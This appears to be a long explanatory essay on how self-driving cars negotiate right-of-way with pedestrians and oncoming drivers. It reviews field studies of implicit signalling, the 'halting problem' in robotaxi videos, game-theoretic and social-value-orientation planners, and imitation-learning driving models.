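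On a street with right-hand traffic, a car that pulls toward the right-hand curb appears to yield both to a pedestrian on that curb and to an oncoming driver. To a pedestrian on the left-hand curb, the same movement suggests that the car will continue. A planner that uses lane position as a signal has to account for everyone who can see the car.

### Pedestrians in three cities

Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today’s traffic*, counted how often people use explicit signals. In November and December 2017, observers watched six places in Leeds, Athens and Munich where pedestrians crossed without traffic lights. Drivers had priority at five of the sites, and the sixth was a zebra crossing. One observer watched the pedestrian and another watched the approaching driver, from just before the pedestrian reached the road until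 the pedestrian had crossed. Of 989 observations, 701 were interactions.

The observers recorded no horns and only two flashes of headlights. Drivers gestured in 19 (4%) of the 475 interactions with data on their hands, and about 6% of pedestrians gestured. By contrast, 89% of pedestrians looked toward the approaching vehicle, and about 80% slowed or stopped before they crossed. At the zebra crossing, 73% of vehicles slowed for the pedestrian and 55% stopped. At the other five sites combined, about 20% slowed and 10% stopped.

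The researchers also questioned 144 pedestrians right after they had crossed. In Leeds and Athens, about half said they had used no information from the driver, and pedestrians there relied significantly more on information from the vehicle, such as its speed and distance, than on the driver. The difference was not significant in Munich, where only 14 people answered.

These results show that drivers rarely wave or flash their lights, but they provide little evidence about eye contact. The team dropped that category after a pilot because observers could not establish it with certainty, though 27% of the pedestrians questioned said they had used it. All the sites were on roads with a speed limit of about 50 km/h, and Lee and colleagues expect more explicit communication on slower roads, at short distances and in deadlocks. Two cars facing each other across a bottleneck fit those conditions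 fairly well.

Later studies support this expectation, though not strongly. University of Leeds' *interACT*, a summary of the project behind both studies, reports that observers using the same approach in a station car park found only marginally more explicit communication at low speeds. *Analysis of Driver and Pedestrian Gesture Use in the Boston Area*, by Şahin İppoliti, Weibert and colleagues, examined recordings of drivers yielding to pedestrians and found that gestures were more common where the situation was ambiguous than where rules settled it. The paper's subtitle suggests that automated vehicles may need more than movement to communicate in such cases.

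Lee and Domeyer summarize an American field study by Pipkorn and colleagues, which found that drivers and pedestrians exchanged cues in 60% of encounters, usually at the start. Later, typically only one of them was still signaling. Explicit cues became more frequent as people got closer. Two-way exchange between moving road users was rarest at zebra crossings and stop signs, which suggests that people negotiate less when the road layout has already settled who goes first.

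Drivers also use movement to decide when to set a rule aside. Zhang and Theisen, in the same collection, studied Germany's priority-to-the-right rule in naturalistic recordings. Road users were more likely to give up their priority if they were turning right, had arrived later, or faced someone already close to the center of the road. A planner based only on the rule would predict that they would go first.

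### The Halting Problem

Brown and Laurier's *The Trouble with Autopilots* (2017) used public videos to study how people interpret the movements of Google's self-driving cars and of cars running Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. According to Vice's *Driving Is Social, Autonomous Cars Aren't, Argues Computer Scientist*, Brown collected 93 videos, most of Autopilot and nine of Google's cars. He used YouTube because the developers made so little data public.

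In *The Halting problem*, Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen (2023) applied the approach to 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, many of them filmed from the back seat by enthusiasts trying out the cars. They analyzed selected sequences in detail to establish what each person did, in what order, and how the others responded. They did not count events across the whole collection.

The University of Copenhagen's press release on the study, *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023), describes the best-known sequence. A family of four stands at the curb of an American residential street with no pedestrian crossing. A driverless car approaches and slows down, and the two adults wave it on. The car stops next to them anyway and stays there for 11 seconds. When the family begins to cross, the car starts moving, and they jump back onto the sidewalk. The passenger rolls down a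 window and apologizes, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

To the family, the slowing car seemed to be offering to let them cross. They declined and waved the car on. When it stopped and stayed put, they reasonably concluded that it had refused their offer and that its own still held. They accepted by stepping out, but at that moment the car started again, in effect withdrawing the offer. Each of the car's movements was cautious or lawful on its own, but their order and timing created a danger that a planner would miss if it checked only whether the present moment was safe. The release does not explain why the car started again. The software may have missed the wave, or detected it without being able to use it.

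An example with invented numbers shows how a habit of stopping could produce this. Suppose human drivers stop 90% of the time when they intend to give way and 3% of the time when they intend to go first. A stop is then 30 times as likely from a driver who is giving way, and pedestrians can learn to rely on it. Suppose a self-driving car also stops 90% of the time when it is going to wait, but stops 45% of the time when it is uncertain and will soon start again. It is then only twice as likely to stop in the first case as in the second. A pedestrian who trusts its stop as much as a human driver's will be far too confident that the car will wait.

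In *The halting problem*, the abstract of an earlier talk, Brown (2021) compares these stops to pauses in conversation. Speakers pause deliberately, for example to get attention, and drivers pause to yield. A sudden halt for no visible reason may break no traffic rule and may often be the safe choice, but it disrupts the timing that other people expect. They may wait for the halted car while it waits for them, so neither proceeds. This is one way the standoff at the example gap can arise.

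In *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024), Brown reports that the cars in the footage most often responded to unusual situations by stopping. Some stopped for trivial reasons, such as a slightly misplaced traffic cone or another driver who was slow to enter a four-way stop. A human driver would resolve such a misunderstanding with a gesture, the horn or a glance.

Brown also doubts that developers can fix the problem one case at a time. They call rare, unanticipated situations "edge cases", and he thinks they assume there is a finite number of them. If new ones never stop appearing, the car will always need a general response to situations it does not recognize, and Brown denies that stopping is a neutral one. His argument does not rule out progress, though, because a car could keep meeting new situations but meet them less and less often.

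### Hesitation at four-way stops

Brown has since filmed self-driving cars in the United States himself, using the same method. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), he says the cars stop at four-way stops and then take a very long time to decide whether to go. When one finally moves, it sometimes starts at the same moment as another car and stops again, and the other drivers cannot tell whether it is going.

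In Google's 2009 test, the car waited for others to come to a complete stop. The cars in Brown's account do start, but too late for others to fit them into the order. People watch for a car that edges forward or slows slightly and act on it at once. If they see no such movement for several seconds, they may take the delay as an offer and set off just as the self-driving car's software also decides to go. The delay may come partly from caution in the planner and partly from the time it takes to predict what everyone else will do, but the account does not separate the two.

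Pelikan concludes from her recordings of shuttle buses that human interaction has no "time-out mode" in which one can stop and think without affecting anybody. A bus that stops suddenly may be doing the safest thing technically, but it frustrates the people behind it and can create new problems. She would rather have the vehicle detect when people are making room for it and accelerate quickly to take the opportunity.

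How well this advice works depends on what happens if the car misreads someone. At the example gap, a car that accepts an oncoming driver's offer too readily can still brake and lose perhaps half a minute, as long as it keeps to the safe distances in RSS. Beside a family at the curb, the same mistake could injure someone. The car also needs to respond promptly there. If it had responded to the wave immediately, it would probably have been gone before anyone stepped out, but after 11 seconds the wave was no longer a reliable guide to what the family would do.

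Like the group, a legal commentator at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society rejects the idea that a stopped car is automatically a safe one. The commentator says that a system that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not should arguably lose its classification as one that needs no human backup.

### How much the videos can show

The 70 videos are not a random sample, because people decided what to film and upload, and the researchers then chose which sequences to analyze. The direction of the bias is unclear, since enthusiasts may have preferred to show successful rides, while videos of failures may attract more viewers. The study also does not show how often the cars halt awkwardly per thousand miles. Human drivers confuse pedestrians too, but the study cannot show whether they do better because the 18 hours of video contain no matched sample of them.

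The researchers reply that they wanted to understand how encounters go wrong, which requires detail more than numbers. Brown adds that the companies treat their cars' performance as a trade secret, so outsiders have to work with what they can see. This is a fair defense of the method, but the method limits what the researchers can conclude. One clear sequence is enough to prove that a stop can mislead people, but the press release's broader statement that self-driving cars have a particularly hard time knowing when to yield is only an impression formed over many hours of watching.

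Researchers with access to the vehicles can collect larger samples. *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users* analyzed 22 hours of video from driverless shuttle trials in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece, combining manual coding with automated analysis to find typical interaction patterns. That is only slightly more footage than Brown's group used, but it came from organized trials rather than from videos people chose to upload.

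The age of the software is a more serious problem. The Halting Problem appeared in 2023, but the group was already using videos of Waymo's taxis and a test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving in 2021. Tesla's system also kept a human driver in charge, so the footage covers two different kinds of product. Waymo's cars have since become noticeably more assertive, as The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025. Brown's 2026 account suggests that self-driving cars still hesitate, but Brown does not date the recordings or say which company's cars they show.

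Engineers also object that descriptions of social behavior are hard to translate into code. Brown agrees that designers have to spell out everything that people take for granted. With Laurier and Vinkhuyzen, he studied recordings of traffic in India, Spain, France, Chile and the United States and identified five elements of movement: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Drivers combine them to make and accept offers, show urgency, make requests and display preferences. The list helps engineers because a planner already controls all five. It could pull in earlier, or avoid creeping forward when it is going to wait, without a theory of manners.

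Choosing how much a car should brake to signal its intention is harder. In a simulator study by Mohammad and colleagues, which Lee and Domeyer also review, an automated car braked briefly to signal its intention to a driver who was about to overtake. The braking changed neither which gaps drivers accepted nor how quickly they responded, perhaps because it was too slight to notice in a simulator. A car can therefore copy a human cue without people recognizing it. Lee and Domeyer also point out that what people normally do often differs from what would be optimal, and that the irregularity of human driving may itself help people coordinate. Two people seldom slow down in exactly the same way, and a small difference can be enough for one of them to go. Two cars running the same software might brake identically, so neither could use the other's braking to work out which should go first.

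Brown and Pelikan present their findings to robotics researchers, hoping they will use them to develop algorithms that industry can eventually adopt. Lee and Domeyer think the wider field still lacks criteria that engineers need, such as a threshold for how early a car must slow for people to treat it as yielding. Without such criteria, a developer can accept that stopping is never neutral and still not know how long a car should wait at the curb before moving again.

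## The view that the car should model and influence other drivers

How long a car should wait at the curb depends on what the people there will do if it moves. Some roboticists therefore want the planner to include a model of how other road users respond to the car, and to use it to predict and influence what they do. They agree with Brown and his colleagues that people interpret every stop, but they want a model of people's responses that software can recalculate several times a second.

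Many planners predict what other drivers will do and then plan the car's path, as if those drivers were moving obstacles that hold their course whatever the car does. The Stanford roboticist Dorsa Sadigh describes this as a common assumption in the industry in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (2020).

At the example gap, the assumption can be self-fulfilling. The software predicts that the oncoming car will keep coming at 5 m/s, so the self-driving car waits. The oncoming driver sees it waiting and keeps coming. A recording would match the prediction, although the driver might have pulled in if the self-driving car had moved first.

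### The freezing robot problem

Roboticists ran into this difficulty in crowds before they did on streets. In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) describe the "freezing robot problem", which affects robots crossing dense crowds. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner rates every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive movements.

Trautman and Krause concluded that the problem had little to do with the forecasts for individuals or the uncertainty in them. In a packed corridor, even a planner that knew exactly where everyone was about to walk might find no opening. People get through such crowds because they make room for each other, which Trautman and Krause call joint collision avoidance. The planner therefore has to predict the robot's path and everyone else's together.

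Tests of a robot in a university cafeteria support modeling how others cooperate. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* reports that a planner with a model of cooperation did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control, at densities near one person per square meter. A state-of-the-art planner without such a model behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

Even on an uncrowded residential street, a single oncoming car can block a bottleneck because there is only one path through. Dense highway traffic can similarly block a car trying to merge. Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, argue that a merging car will freeze if it relies only on road priorities and treats other drivers as moving objects. Their planner continually estimates how cooperative each driver is, and it deadlocked less often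 than planners that search for a maneuver on the spot.

### Planning with the response included

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, put the other driver's response inside the car's own planning problem. Let *r* be a plan for the car and *h* a plan for the human driver. If *H*(*r*, *h*) is the human's reward, the software computes the human's best response to each plan,

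best(*r*) = the *h* that maximizes *H*(*r*, *h*),

and then chooses the *r* that maximizes the car's own reward, *R*(*r*, best(*r*)). The human's reward function comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which software works backward from recorded driving to the rewards that would make it the best choice.

The resulting cars made moves that nobody had programmed as signals. One merged in front of a person to slow them down, and another blocked two lanes to move a driver into a third. At an intersection, a car backed up slightly so that the other driver would go first. This is a clear case of implicit communication, and the car's calculation produced it because it gets the other driver to go. Sadigh and colleagues' user study suggests that people respond to such moves as planned.

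This model makes the strong assumption that the car moves first. At the example gap, the human's best response to a car that goes is to wait, so the car loses nothing by going. If the car waits, the human goes and the car loses 5 seconds. A planner built this way would always go, and two cars running it would both go. Sadigh and colleagues soften the assumption by treating the human as "noisily optimal", meaning that the human is more likely, but not certain, to choose better actions. With the example's payoffs, going is then better than waiting only if the other driver fails to respond less than once in 200 encounters, because a crash is 200 times as bad as the 5-second wait.

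### From slowing down to a decision

A more careful planner starts with a probability that the other driver will yield and updates it based on what the driver does. Suppose that at the example gap the software gives even odds that the oncoming driver will yield or is committed to going, and that each observed slowing is 8 times as likely from a driver who will yield. By Bayes' rule, each slowing multiplies the odds that the driver will yield by 8. The expected losses follow from these odds and the payoffs in the game of chicken.

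| Slowings seen | Odds of yielding | Chance the driver is committed | Loss from going | Loss from waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 500 s | 7.5 s |
| 1 | 8 to 1 | 11% | 111 s | 9.4 s |
| 2 | 64 to 1 | 1.5% | 15.4 s | 9.9 s |
| 3 | 512 to 1 | 0.2% | 1.9 s | 10.0 s |

The car should go only when the chance that the other driver won't yield is below about 1%. After the other driver has slowed twice, the software's estimate of the chance of yielding is more than 98%, which is not quite enough, so the car should wait until the driver slows a third time.

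The calculation treats the three slowings as independent, but, like slowing and then stopping, they rarely are. If each slowing after the first is only twice as likely from a yielding driver as from one who won't yield, the car needs five slowings in all (8 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 128). The car also needs more evidence when the starting odds are lower. For a type of vehicle that yields only one time in ten, three independent slowings give odds of 57 to 1, and the car should wait for a fourth.

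### Why creeping forward helps

A self-driving car that waits at its end of the bottleneck learns little about whether the other driver would yield, because that driver may keep driving either way. If the car creeps forward, a driver who would yield has a reason to brake. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) had their planner look for such moves. The car inched forward at an intersection to see whether it could go through, and this active probing worked significantly better than passive estimation.

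At each step, their method rewards the car for reducing its uncertainty and, with a separate weight, for progress toward its goal. The software measures uncertainty as entropy, which is 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely and 0 when one is certain, and the first part of the reward is the drop in entropy. Suppose the other driver is equally likely to be yielding or committed, and that when the car creeps, 80% of yielding drivers slow down and 10% of committed ones do. One look at the other driver removes about 0.4 bits of uncertainty on average. If those figures are 20% and 10% when the car stands still, one look removes only about 0.01 bits.

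Creeping also changes what the other driver believes. That driver faces the same payoffs and should go only if more than 99% sure that the self-driving car will wait. If the driver thinks there is a 0.5% chance that the car will go, and a short movement raises that to 2%, yielding becomes the better choice. The movement needs little room. Under the RSS formula, two cars approaching at 5 m/s need 14.5 m between them, but 8.5 m is enough if one of them is creeping at 1 m/s.

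Probing how another driver will react works only if the car can still withdraw. In one test of *MARC* (2023), a planner that prepares for several possible reactions, for example, the car had to pass a parked vehicle against oncoming traffic. It first moved left. When the software judged that the oncoming vehicle was unlikely to yield, the car returned to its lane, waited, and passed once there was enough time and space.

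### Putting a number on courtesy

Drivers differ in how readily they give way, and social psychologists have a measure for this. Social value orientation is a number, written as an angle, for how much weight a person gives another's outcome relative to their own. *RACE-SM* (2024), a study of highway merging, traces the angle to a ring diagram by Griesinger and colleagues. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, brought it into a planner. For a driver with angle φ,

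utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other's reward.

An egoistic driver has an angle near 0° and considers only their own reward. A prosocial driver, near 45°, weights both rewards equally, and an altruist, near 90°, considers only the other's. Negative angles describe competitive drivers, who gain from the other's loss. In the psychological studies that Schwarting and colleagues cite, about 40% of people are individualistic and about 50% prosocial, so a planner that models every driver as egoistic will mispredict many of them.

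Suppose the oncoming driver at the gap is right beside an opening between parked cars and would lose only 2 seconds by pulling in, while the self-driving car would lose 5 by waiting. The driver prefers to wait if 2 cos φ is less than 5 sin φ, which is true when φ is above about 22°. A prosocial driver therefore pulls in, but an egoistic one does not. If either would lose 5 seconds by waiting, the driver prefers to wait only when φ is above 45°.

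The software infers a driver's angle by computing the path a driver would take at each of a range of candidate angles and comparing these paths with what the driver actually does. It then solves for a Nash equilibrium among all the drivers' plans. Schwarting and colleagues chose an equilibrium over a leader-follower model because in much traffic it is unclear who leads.

Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on recordings of 92 human merges into congested traffic on U.S. Highway 101. Compared with a baseline that assumed each driver treats the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes, modeling the merge as a game between selfish drivers reduced the squared position error by 5%. Using the single angle that best fitted each driver reduced it by 18%, and re-estimating the angle during the merge reduced it by 25%. A 25% drop in squared error means that the typical distance between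 predicted and actual position fell by about 13%, a modest gain in prediction. The researchers tested the car's own merges and left turns only in simulation.

The angle also seems less fixed than the psychology suggests, and more like a description of what a driver is doing at the moment. In one recorded merge, the driver already in the lane looked egoistic after 2 seconds and prosocial after 5, when they dropped back to open a gap. Once the other car was in, they closed up and looked egoistic again. Merging drivers were also significantly more competitive than the others, perhaps as much because they were running out of lane as because of their personalities. In a simulated merge, the estimate of the angle was vague until the cars began to interact and only then converged on the true value, which is another reason for a self-driving car to creep forward.

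### Software trained on narrow streets

*Learning to Robustly Negotiate Bi-Directional Lane Usage in High-Conflict Driving Scenarios* (Killing, Villaflor and Dolan, 2021) studies a situation almost exactly like the example street, without the separate lanes of a highway merge. Two cars approach each other between randomly parked cars, with gaps to pull into. They cannot communicate, and neither has priority. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Research Could Help Solve Last Mile Delivery Challenges*, Killing called the subject "the unwritten rules of the road".

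Each simulated car chooses among three behaviors. It can drive on in the shared lane at 8 m/s, pull over to the right, or stop in the shared lane. It chooses again after a random interval of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, because real drivers do not take turns. Within 80 m of each other, each car earns a reward proportional to

(1 − *c*) × own speed + *c* × other's speed,

where *c* is its cooperativeness, from 0 (selfish) to 0.5 (indifferent to who goes first). This is social value orientation in another notation, with *c* = 0.5 corresponding to 45°. Each car observes its own *c* but not the other's.

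The cars learned by driving against copies of themselves, with *c* drawn at random. The part of the software that drives had only its own car's sensor readings, so it had to learn to deal with another car without being told how cooperative it was. During training, a part called the critic, which scores the chosen actions, also had access to the other car's cooperativeness, steering and acceleration. This extra information kept the training stable.

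Killing and colleagues compared the trained cars with two hand-written rules. A car that pulled into the next gap whenever the other car came within 90 m got through in 89.1% of encounters. One that calculated the furthest gap it could reach in time got through in 96.4%. The trained cars got through in 99.1%, and did nearly as well against cars from other training runs. In one evaluation, moderately selfish cars (*c* = 0.3, about 23° as an angle) did best, getting through in 99.5% of encounters with opponents of any cooperativeness, more often than fully impartial cars.

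The hand-written rules failed mostly when the two cars had mirror-image options. The trained cars could break the symmetry even when both ran the same software with the same *c*. Killing and colleagues think this is because the cars respond to fine details of each other's movement. That is encouraging for streets with many robotaxis of one make, where identical behavior could otherwise leave two of them waiting for each other.

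With a success rate of 99.1%, the software still failed in about one encounter in 110, either by colliding or by running out of time. The rewards may be part of the reason. The software earned 8 points for getting through and lost points equal to the car's speed in meters per second for a collision, with a minimum penalty of 3, so a crash at full speed lost about as many points as a success earned. As Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warned, software trained with a small crash penalty may learn to accept a few crashes. The software has also never been tested in a real car or with human drivers.

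Other researchers have tested planners on real roads but reported their results in less detail. *Reinforcement Learning based Negotiation-aware Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes a planner that adjusts how far ahead it predicts. On narrow lanes it finished sooner than one with a fixed prediction horizon, apparently because it hesitated less. The researchers also ran it on a real vehicle.

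### Finding a place to meet

On a street with parked cars, a car that decides to yield also needs somewhere to do it. Zhang, Guang and colleagues (2024), in *Scene Modeling of Autonomous Vehicles Avoiding Stationary and Moving Vehicles on Narrow Roads*, calculate the space each car would take up if it kept as close to the parked cars and curb on its own side as its turning circle allows. The cars cannot pass each other where these two spaces overlap, but they could anywhere else.

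The software then estimates where the cars would meet if both held their speed. If the road there is too narrow, the car must slow down to use a nearer gap or speed up to reach a farther one. The software favors long gaps close to the expected meeting point, and gaps it has chosen in recent decisions. Favoring recent choices keeps the car from switching back and forth, which would make its intentions hard for the oncoming driver to read. The car can drive nose first into a small gap when time is short, or reverse in when there is time so that it can set off again sooner.

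In simulations of four street layouts, with 25 runs each, the planner completed 88% to 96% of runs without a collision. An earlier planner for narrow roads completed 68% to 88%, and a general-purpose one as little as 4%. The oncoming cars replayed recorded paths and could not react, so Zhang and colleagues could attribute every collision to the planner. For the same reason, the figures measure how well the planner avoids other cars but not how well it negotiates with their drivers.

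The physical tests included people, but the vehicles were 26 cm long and volunteers steered the oncoming one from above. The planner avoided a collision in 9 of 10 trials. When volunteers drove both vehicles through the same narrow layout, 2 of 10 attempts succeeded at the efficient gap, 4 ended in collisions, and in 4 a driver held back at the end of the street. People probably steer toy-sized cars worse than they drive on the road, so the comparison overstates the software's advantage. In one trial a volunteer hesitated to advance. When the self-driving vehicle began to back into the gap, the volunteer took this as yielding and drove on.

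None of these planners makes much use of traffic law, which can settle many encounters on its own. Shu and colleagues, whose shuttle-bus software distinguishes absolute from relative precedence, convert precedence into a number between −1 and 1. A pedestrian on a crosswalk gets 1 and a driver facing a red light gets −1. Relative precedence, such as a car going straight has over one turning left, stays within ±0.25. The higher a road user's number, the more weight its model gives to holding course and the less it penalizes accelerating, so the game produces more assertive driving from whoever has priority.

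In their simulation of a junction with yield signs, the bus gave way despite having priority when the game left out traffic rules, and went first when the game included them. They also drove a real shuttle bus through a junction with stop signs on the side road. The bus stopped at the line, set off after an oncoming car had turned and a pedestrian had crossed, and slowed again for pedestrians on the far side. The law had largely decided the order at that junction, but it gives neither car precedence on the flat residential street, so the planner there would have only the game to rely on.

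### Google's car and the bus

On February 14, 2016, a Google test car was driving itself along a main road in Mountain View, California. According to Google's accident report to the state's motor vehicle department, the car had moved to the right side of a wide lane to turn right and had stopped because sandbags around a storm drain blocked its way. When it had a chance, it began to pull back toward the middle of the lane at less than 2 mph. A public bus was approaching from behind at about 15 mph. The software had detected the bus but predicted it would yield because the car was ahead of it. The test driver saw the bus in the mirror, expected the same, and did not intervene. About three seconds later, the car struck the side of the bus. Nobody was hurt.

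Google accepted some responsibility, because there would have been no collision if its car had not moved. It then changed the software to expect buses and other large vehicles to yield less often than cars do, which in the example means lowering the starting odds for buses. This was sensible, but the bus driver's behavior mattered too. If the car had needed to see the bus slow three times before moving into its path, or had withdrawn when the bus did not slow, it would have stayed where it was regardless of its starting odds.

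The collision supports a common objection to this approach: the car's safety depends on a model of people that may be wrong. With a threshold of 1%, even small errors can change the car's decision. If a yielding driver is only 3 times as likely to slow as a committed one, three slowings leave a 3.6% chance that the driver is committed. Software that assumes a ratio of 8 would put the chance at 0.2% and go.

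Simulation can hide such errors. In *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, Trautman and Patel (2020) tested a learned crowd planner whose developers had observed no collisions in simulation. On recordings of real pedestrians, 17% of its runs were unsafe. Trautman and Patel attribute the difference to simulated people stepping aside too readily. Recorded pedestrians, however, cannot step aside for the robot at all, so the planner's real performance is probably between the two results.

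The best reply is to divide the work as defenders of RSS propose, with the planner deciding who should go and a formal rule preventing collisions. Such a rule could have stopped the car's sideways movement once the bus was too close, whatever the software predicted. Schwarting and colleagues also include safety constraints in their optimization. Under this arrangement, the negotiating planner does less than its designers sometimes claim, but its role is much easier to defend.

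### The cost of computing everyone's response

Predicting everyone together is much harder than predicting each person separately. Trautman and Patel calculate that if each person can move in 8 directions at each step, *n* people have 8 to the power *nT* possible futures over *T* steps. Over ten steps, one person has about a billion possible futures, and two people have more than a billion billion. Crosato, Shum and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation*, also object to the long computations that game-theoretic planners need to find a Nash equilibrium. They use reinforcement learning to make a car considerate toward pedestrians, which moves most of the computing into training.

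The objection that this kind of planning takes too long to compute is much weaker now. Trautman and Patel's own planner recalculates in about 0.2 seconds on a laptop. Shu and colleagues solve their game ten times a second and use less than 30% of the time available, even at a busy simulated junction. These planners are fast because they search near a starting guess instead of comparing every possible future. The bottleneck has two stable outcomes, one for each car going first, and a local search may settle on whichever is closer to its starting guess. Shu and colleagues take that guess from the traffic rules. Where there are no rules, the designer's choice of starting guess could decide who goes first.

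### Taking advantage of courteous drivers

Software that can estimate how courteous drivers are can also exploit their courtesy. The car in Sadigh and colleagues' 2016 experiments merged ahead of people because its model predicted that they would brake, and it gained partly by slowing them down. A planner could go further and be assertive only with drivers who have high angles, who would then wait more often than others because they are polite.

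Social value orientation also offers a remedy, since the designer has to choose the car's own angle too. At 45°, the car counts another driver's lost second as equal to its own and takes the gap only if that saves time overall. *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021) goes further and proposes that the automated cars should provide the courtesy, for instance by opening gaps for merging vehicles, because many planners make restrictive assumptions about how people will behave. *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022) supports the same policy on safety grounds, because people vary too widely in altruism for a car to rely on it.

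Schwarting and colleagues warn that conservative driving leaves self-driving cars vulnerable to aggressive drivers. A driver who is more than 99% sure that the self-driving car will wait does best by going, and a formal safety rule that guarantees the car will brake makes it easy to be that sure. The self-driving car loses only 5 seconds at the gap, though, and traffic keeps moving. The delay becomes serious in heavy traffic, where a car that always gives way may never get to turn or merge.

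Exploiting drivers who slow early could also make the model less accurate. A robotaxi fleet meets the same residents every day, and all its cars may run the same planner. If those cars keep taking the gap from anyone who slows early, residents may learn to stop doing so, and software trained on older recordings would then overestimate how often people yield. Neither 92 highway merges nor a simulated street where the other driver is a copy of the same software can show whether people would adapt this way.

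## The view that the car should learn from human driving

Planners that model other drivers depend on numbers their designers choose, such as the weight given to courtesy or the initial probability that a bus will yield. Other developers would rather have the car learn all of this from recordings of people driving. They argue that the norms for narrow streets and parking lots are too numerous to list and vary too much by place for one set of rules, but that ordinary driving reflects them, including those no driver could put into words. On London's one-lane streets, for example, opposing drivers settle who goes first in an "unspoken language", according to The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026).

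Earlier researchers measured such norms one at a time. Huang, Zhang and Peng (2018), in *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior*, argued that robot cars must learn the "etiquette" of the local driving culture. They used data from a Michigan project that had equipped 2,800 vehicles with recording devices. In 161,009 episodes of one car following another, drivers stayed on average 1.42 seconds behind the car in front on highways and 2.07 seconds on local roads. An engineer can copy such figures into a planner. But they measured only ten quantities, for driving freely, following and changing lanes, and none of them covers who goes first at a gap. A system that learns directly from recordings doesn't need a list of quantities chosen in advance.

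### Copying a driver

In imitation learning, software learns to reproduce what a human driver did. A neural network receives the camera images and other sensor data from one moment of a recorded drive and predicts the car's path over the next few seconds. Training adjusts the network to bring its prediction closer to the path the driver took. If the driver pulled in behind a parked car as a van approached, the network learns from the timing of that move, without anyone having to write a rule for the situation.

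In training, the network learns from recordings of human driving, and the recorded car follows the human's path whatever the network predicts. Engineers call this open loop. When the network drives, its choices change what the car sees next, which is called closed loop. A small error can then put the car in a situation that no recorded driver faced, where the network is more likely to make another.

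Suppose the software makes ten choices a second, and each has a 0.1% chance of taking the car off the recorded paths. In a 10-second encounter, the car would be off course for an average of 0.1 of its 100 choices if it always recovered at once, and about 4.9 if it never recovered. Without recovery, doubling the encounter to 20 seconds would raise the average to about 18.8, almost four times as many. At the example gap, careful drivers seldom end up nose to nose, and few recordings show anyone backing out. Software that enters slightly too late ends up in that position with little to imitate.

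Tests of current systems confirm that a model that copies human drivers closely does not necessarily drive well. Xiaomi EV's *DriveFoundry* (2026) compares the Chinese carmaker's own model, Xiaomi-Drive-o1, with two from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The second column below gives the average distance, over 5 seconds, between the path each model chose and the one the human drove. The other columns give results from 1,607 closed-loop simulated scenarios.

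| Model | Error against recording | Off-road rate | Close-encounter rate | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.34 m | 19.9% | 20.7% | 59.0% |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 1.35 m | 10.3% | 21.9% | 64.3% |
| Xiaomi-Drive-o1 (larger version) | 0.71 m | 9.8% | 19.1% | 62.6% |

NVIDIA's two models match the recordings equally well, but the newer one leaves the road half as often. Xiaomi's model matches the recordings with about half the error of NVIDIA's models, but it is only slightly safer than Alpamayo 2 Super and makes less progress.

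### How a current system is trained

Xiaomi's engineers start with a general model that already relates images to text, and train it in three stages. The model first learns to answer questions about driving scenes, such as which objects matter and what is wrong with a proposed path. It then learns to produce paths from recorded driving. Here the engineers also search for alternative plans, which human experts and other models assess, so that the model learns about more than what the recorded driver did. The last stage adds reinforcement learning, in which written rules score the model's own proposals on scene geometry, traffic constraints and the car's motion. The engineers keep recorded examples in the training so that the model does not lose what it learned from them.

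Reinforcement learning lets the software improve on the human drivers it learned from, but only in ways that the reward measures. Xiaomi's assessments cover safety, comfort, efficiency, compliance and following the route, but not whether an oncoming driver understood what the car was going to do. Improving one measure can also worsen another. In the same simulator, a rival model, Qwen-Drive, left the road in 12% of scenarios after reinforcement learning, down from 24%, but its rate of close encounters rose from 38% to 41% and its progress fell from 54% to 48%.

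Several recent models also reason about the scene before they choose a path, and can put that reasoning into words. Xiaomi's model identifies the factors that matter, such as a pedestrian entering the car's path, and links each to a decision. The 14 possible decisions include "yield" and "proceed with priority", so the model has to decide right-of-way explicitly. Human annotators agreed with its speed-related decision in 81.5% of 1,000 test scenes.

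The reasoning step helps most where two scenes look alike but require different behavior. In one test of 200 short clips, the model had to decide whether a stationary vehicle was queuing or should be driven around. It passed 73.5% of the clips with the reasoning step and 45.5% without it. Writing out sentences takes time, so the model passes most of its reasoning between its parts as numbers and uses more computing only on harder scenes. In a small version of the model, this approach used 28% of the computing tokens that full reasoning needs and produced almost the same rate of close encounters. Xiaomi ran the system ten times a second on a car on public roads, but the measured results come from recordings and simulation.

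### On London's streets

In Britain, Wayve is the company most closely associated with this view. Fortune (2026) reports that it trains its software on millions of hours of data gathered by its cars, without the detailed maps and hand-coded rules that other developers use. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* describes how the company's first demonstration system learned to drive in a day from camera footage while a safety driver occasionally corrected it. With less than 40 hours of driving from around Cambridge, the model could soon drive around the block and respond to traffic lights. By 2020 Wayve had moved on to London and its narrow streets lined with parked cars.

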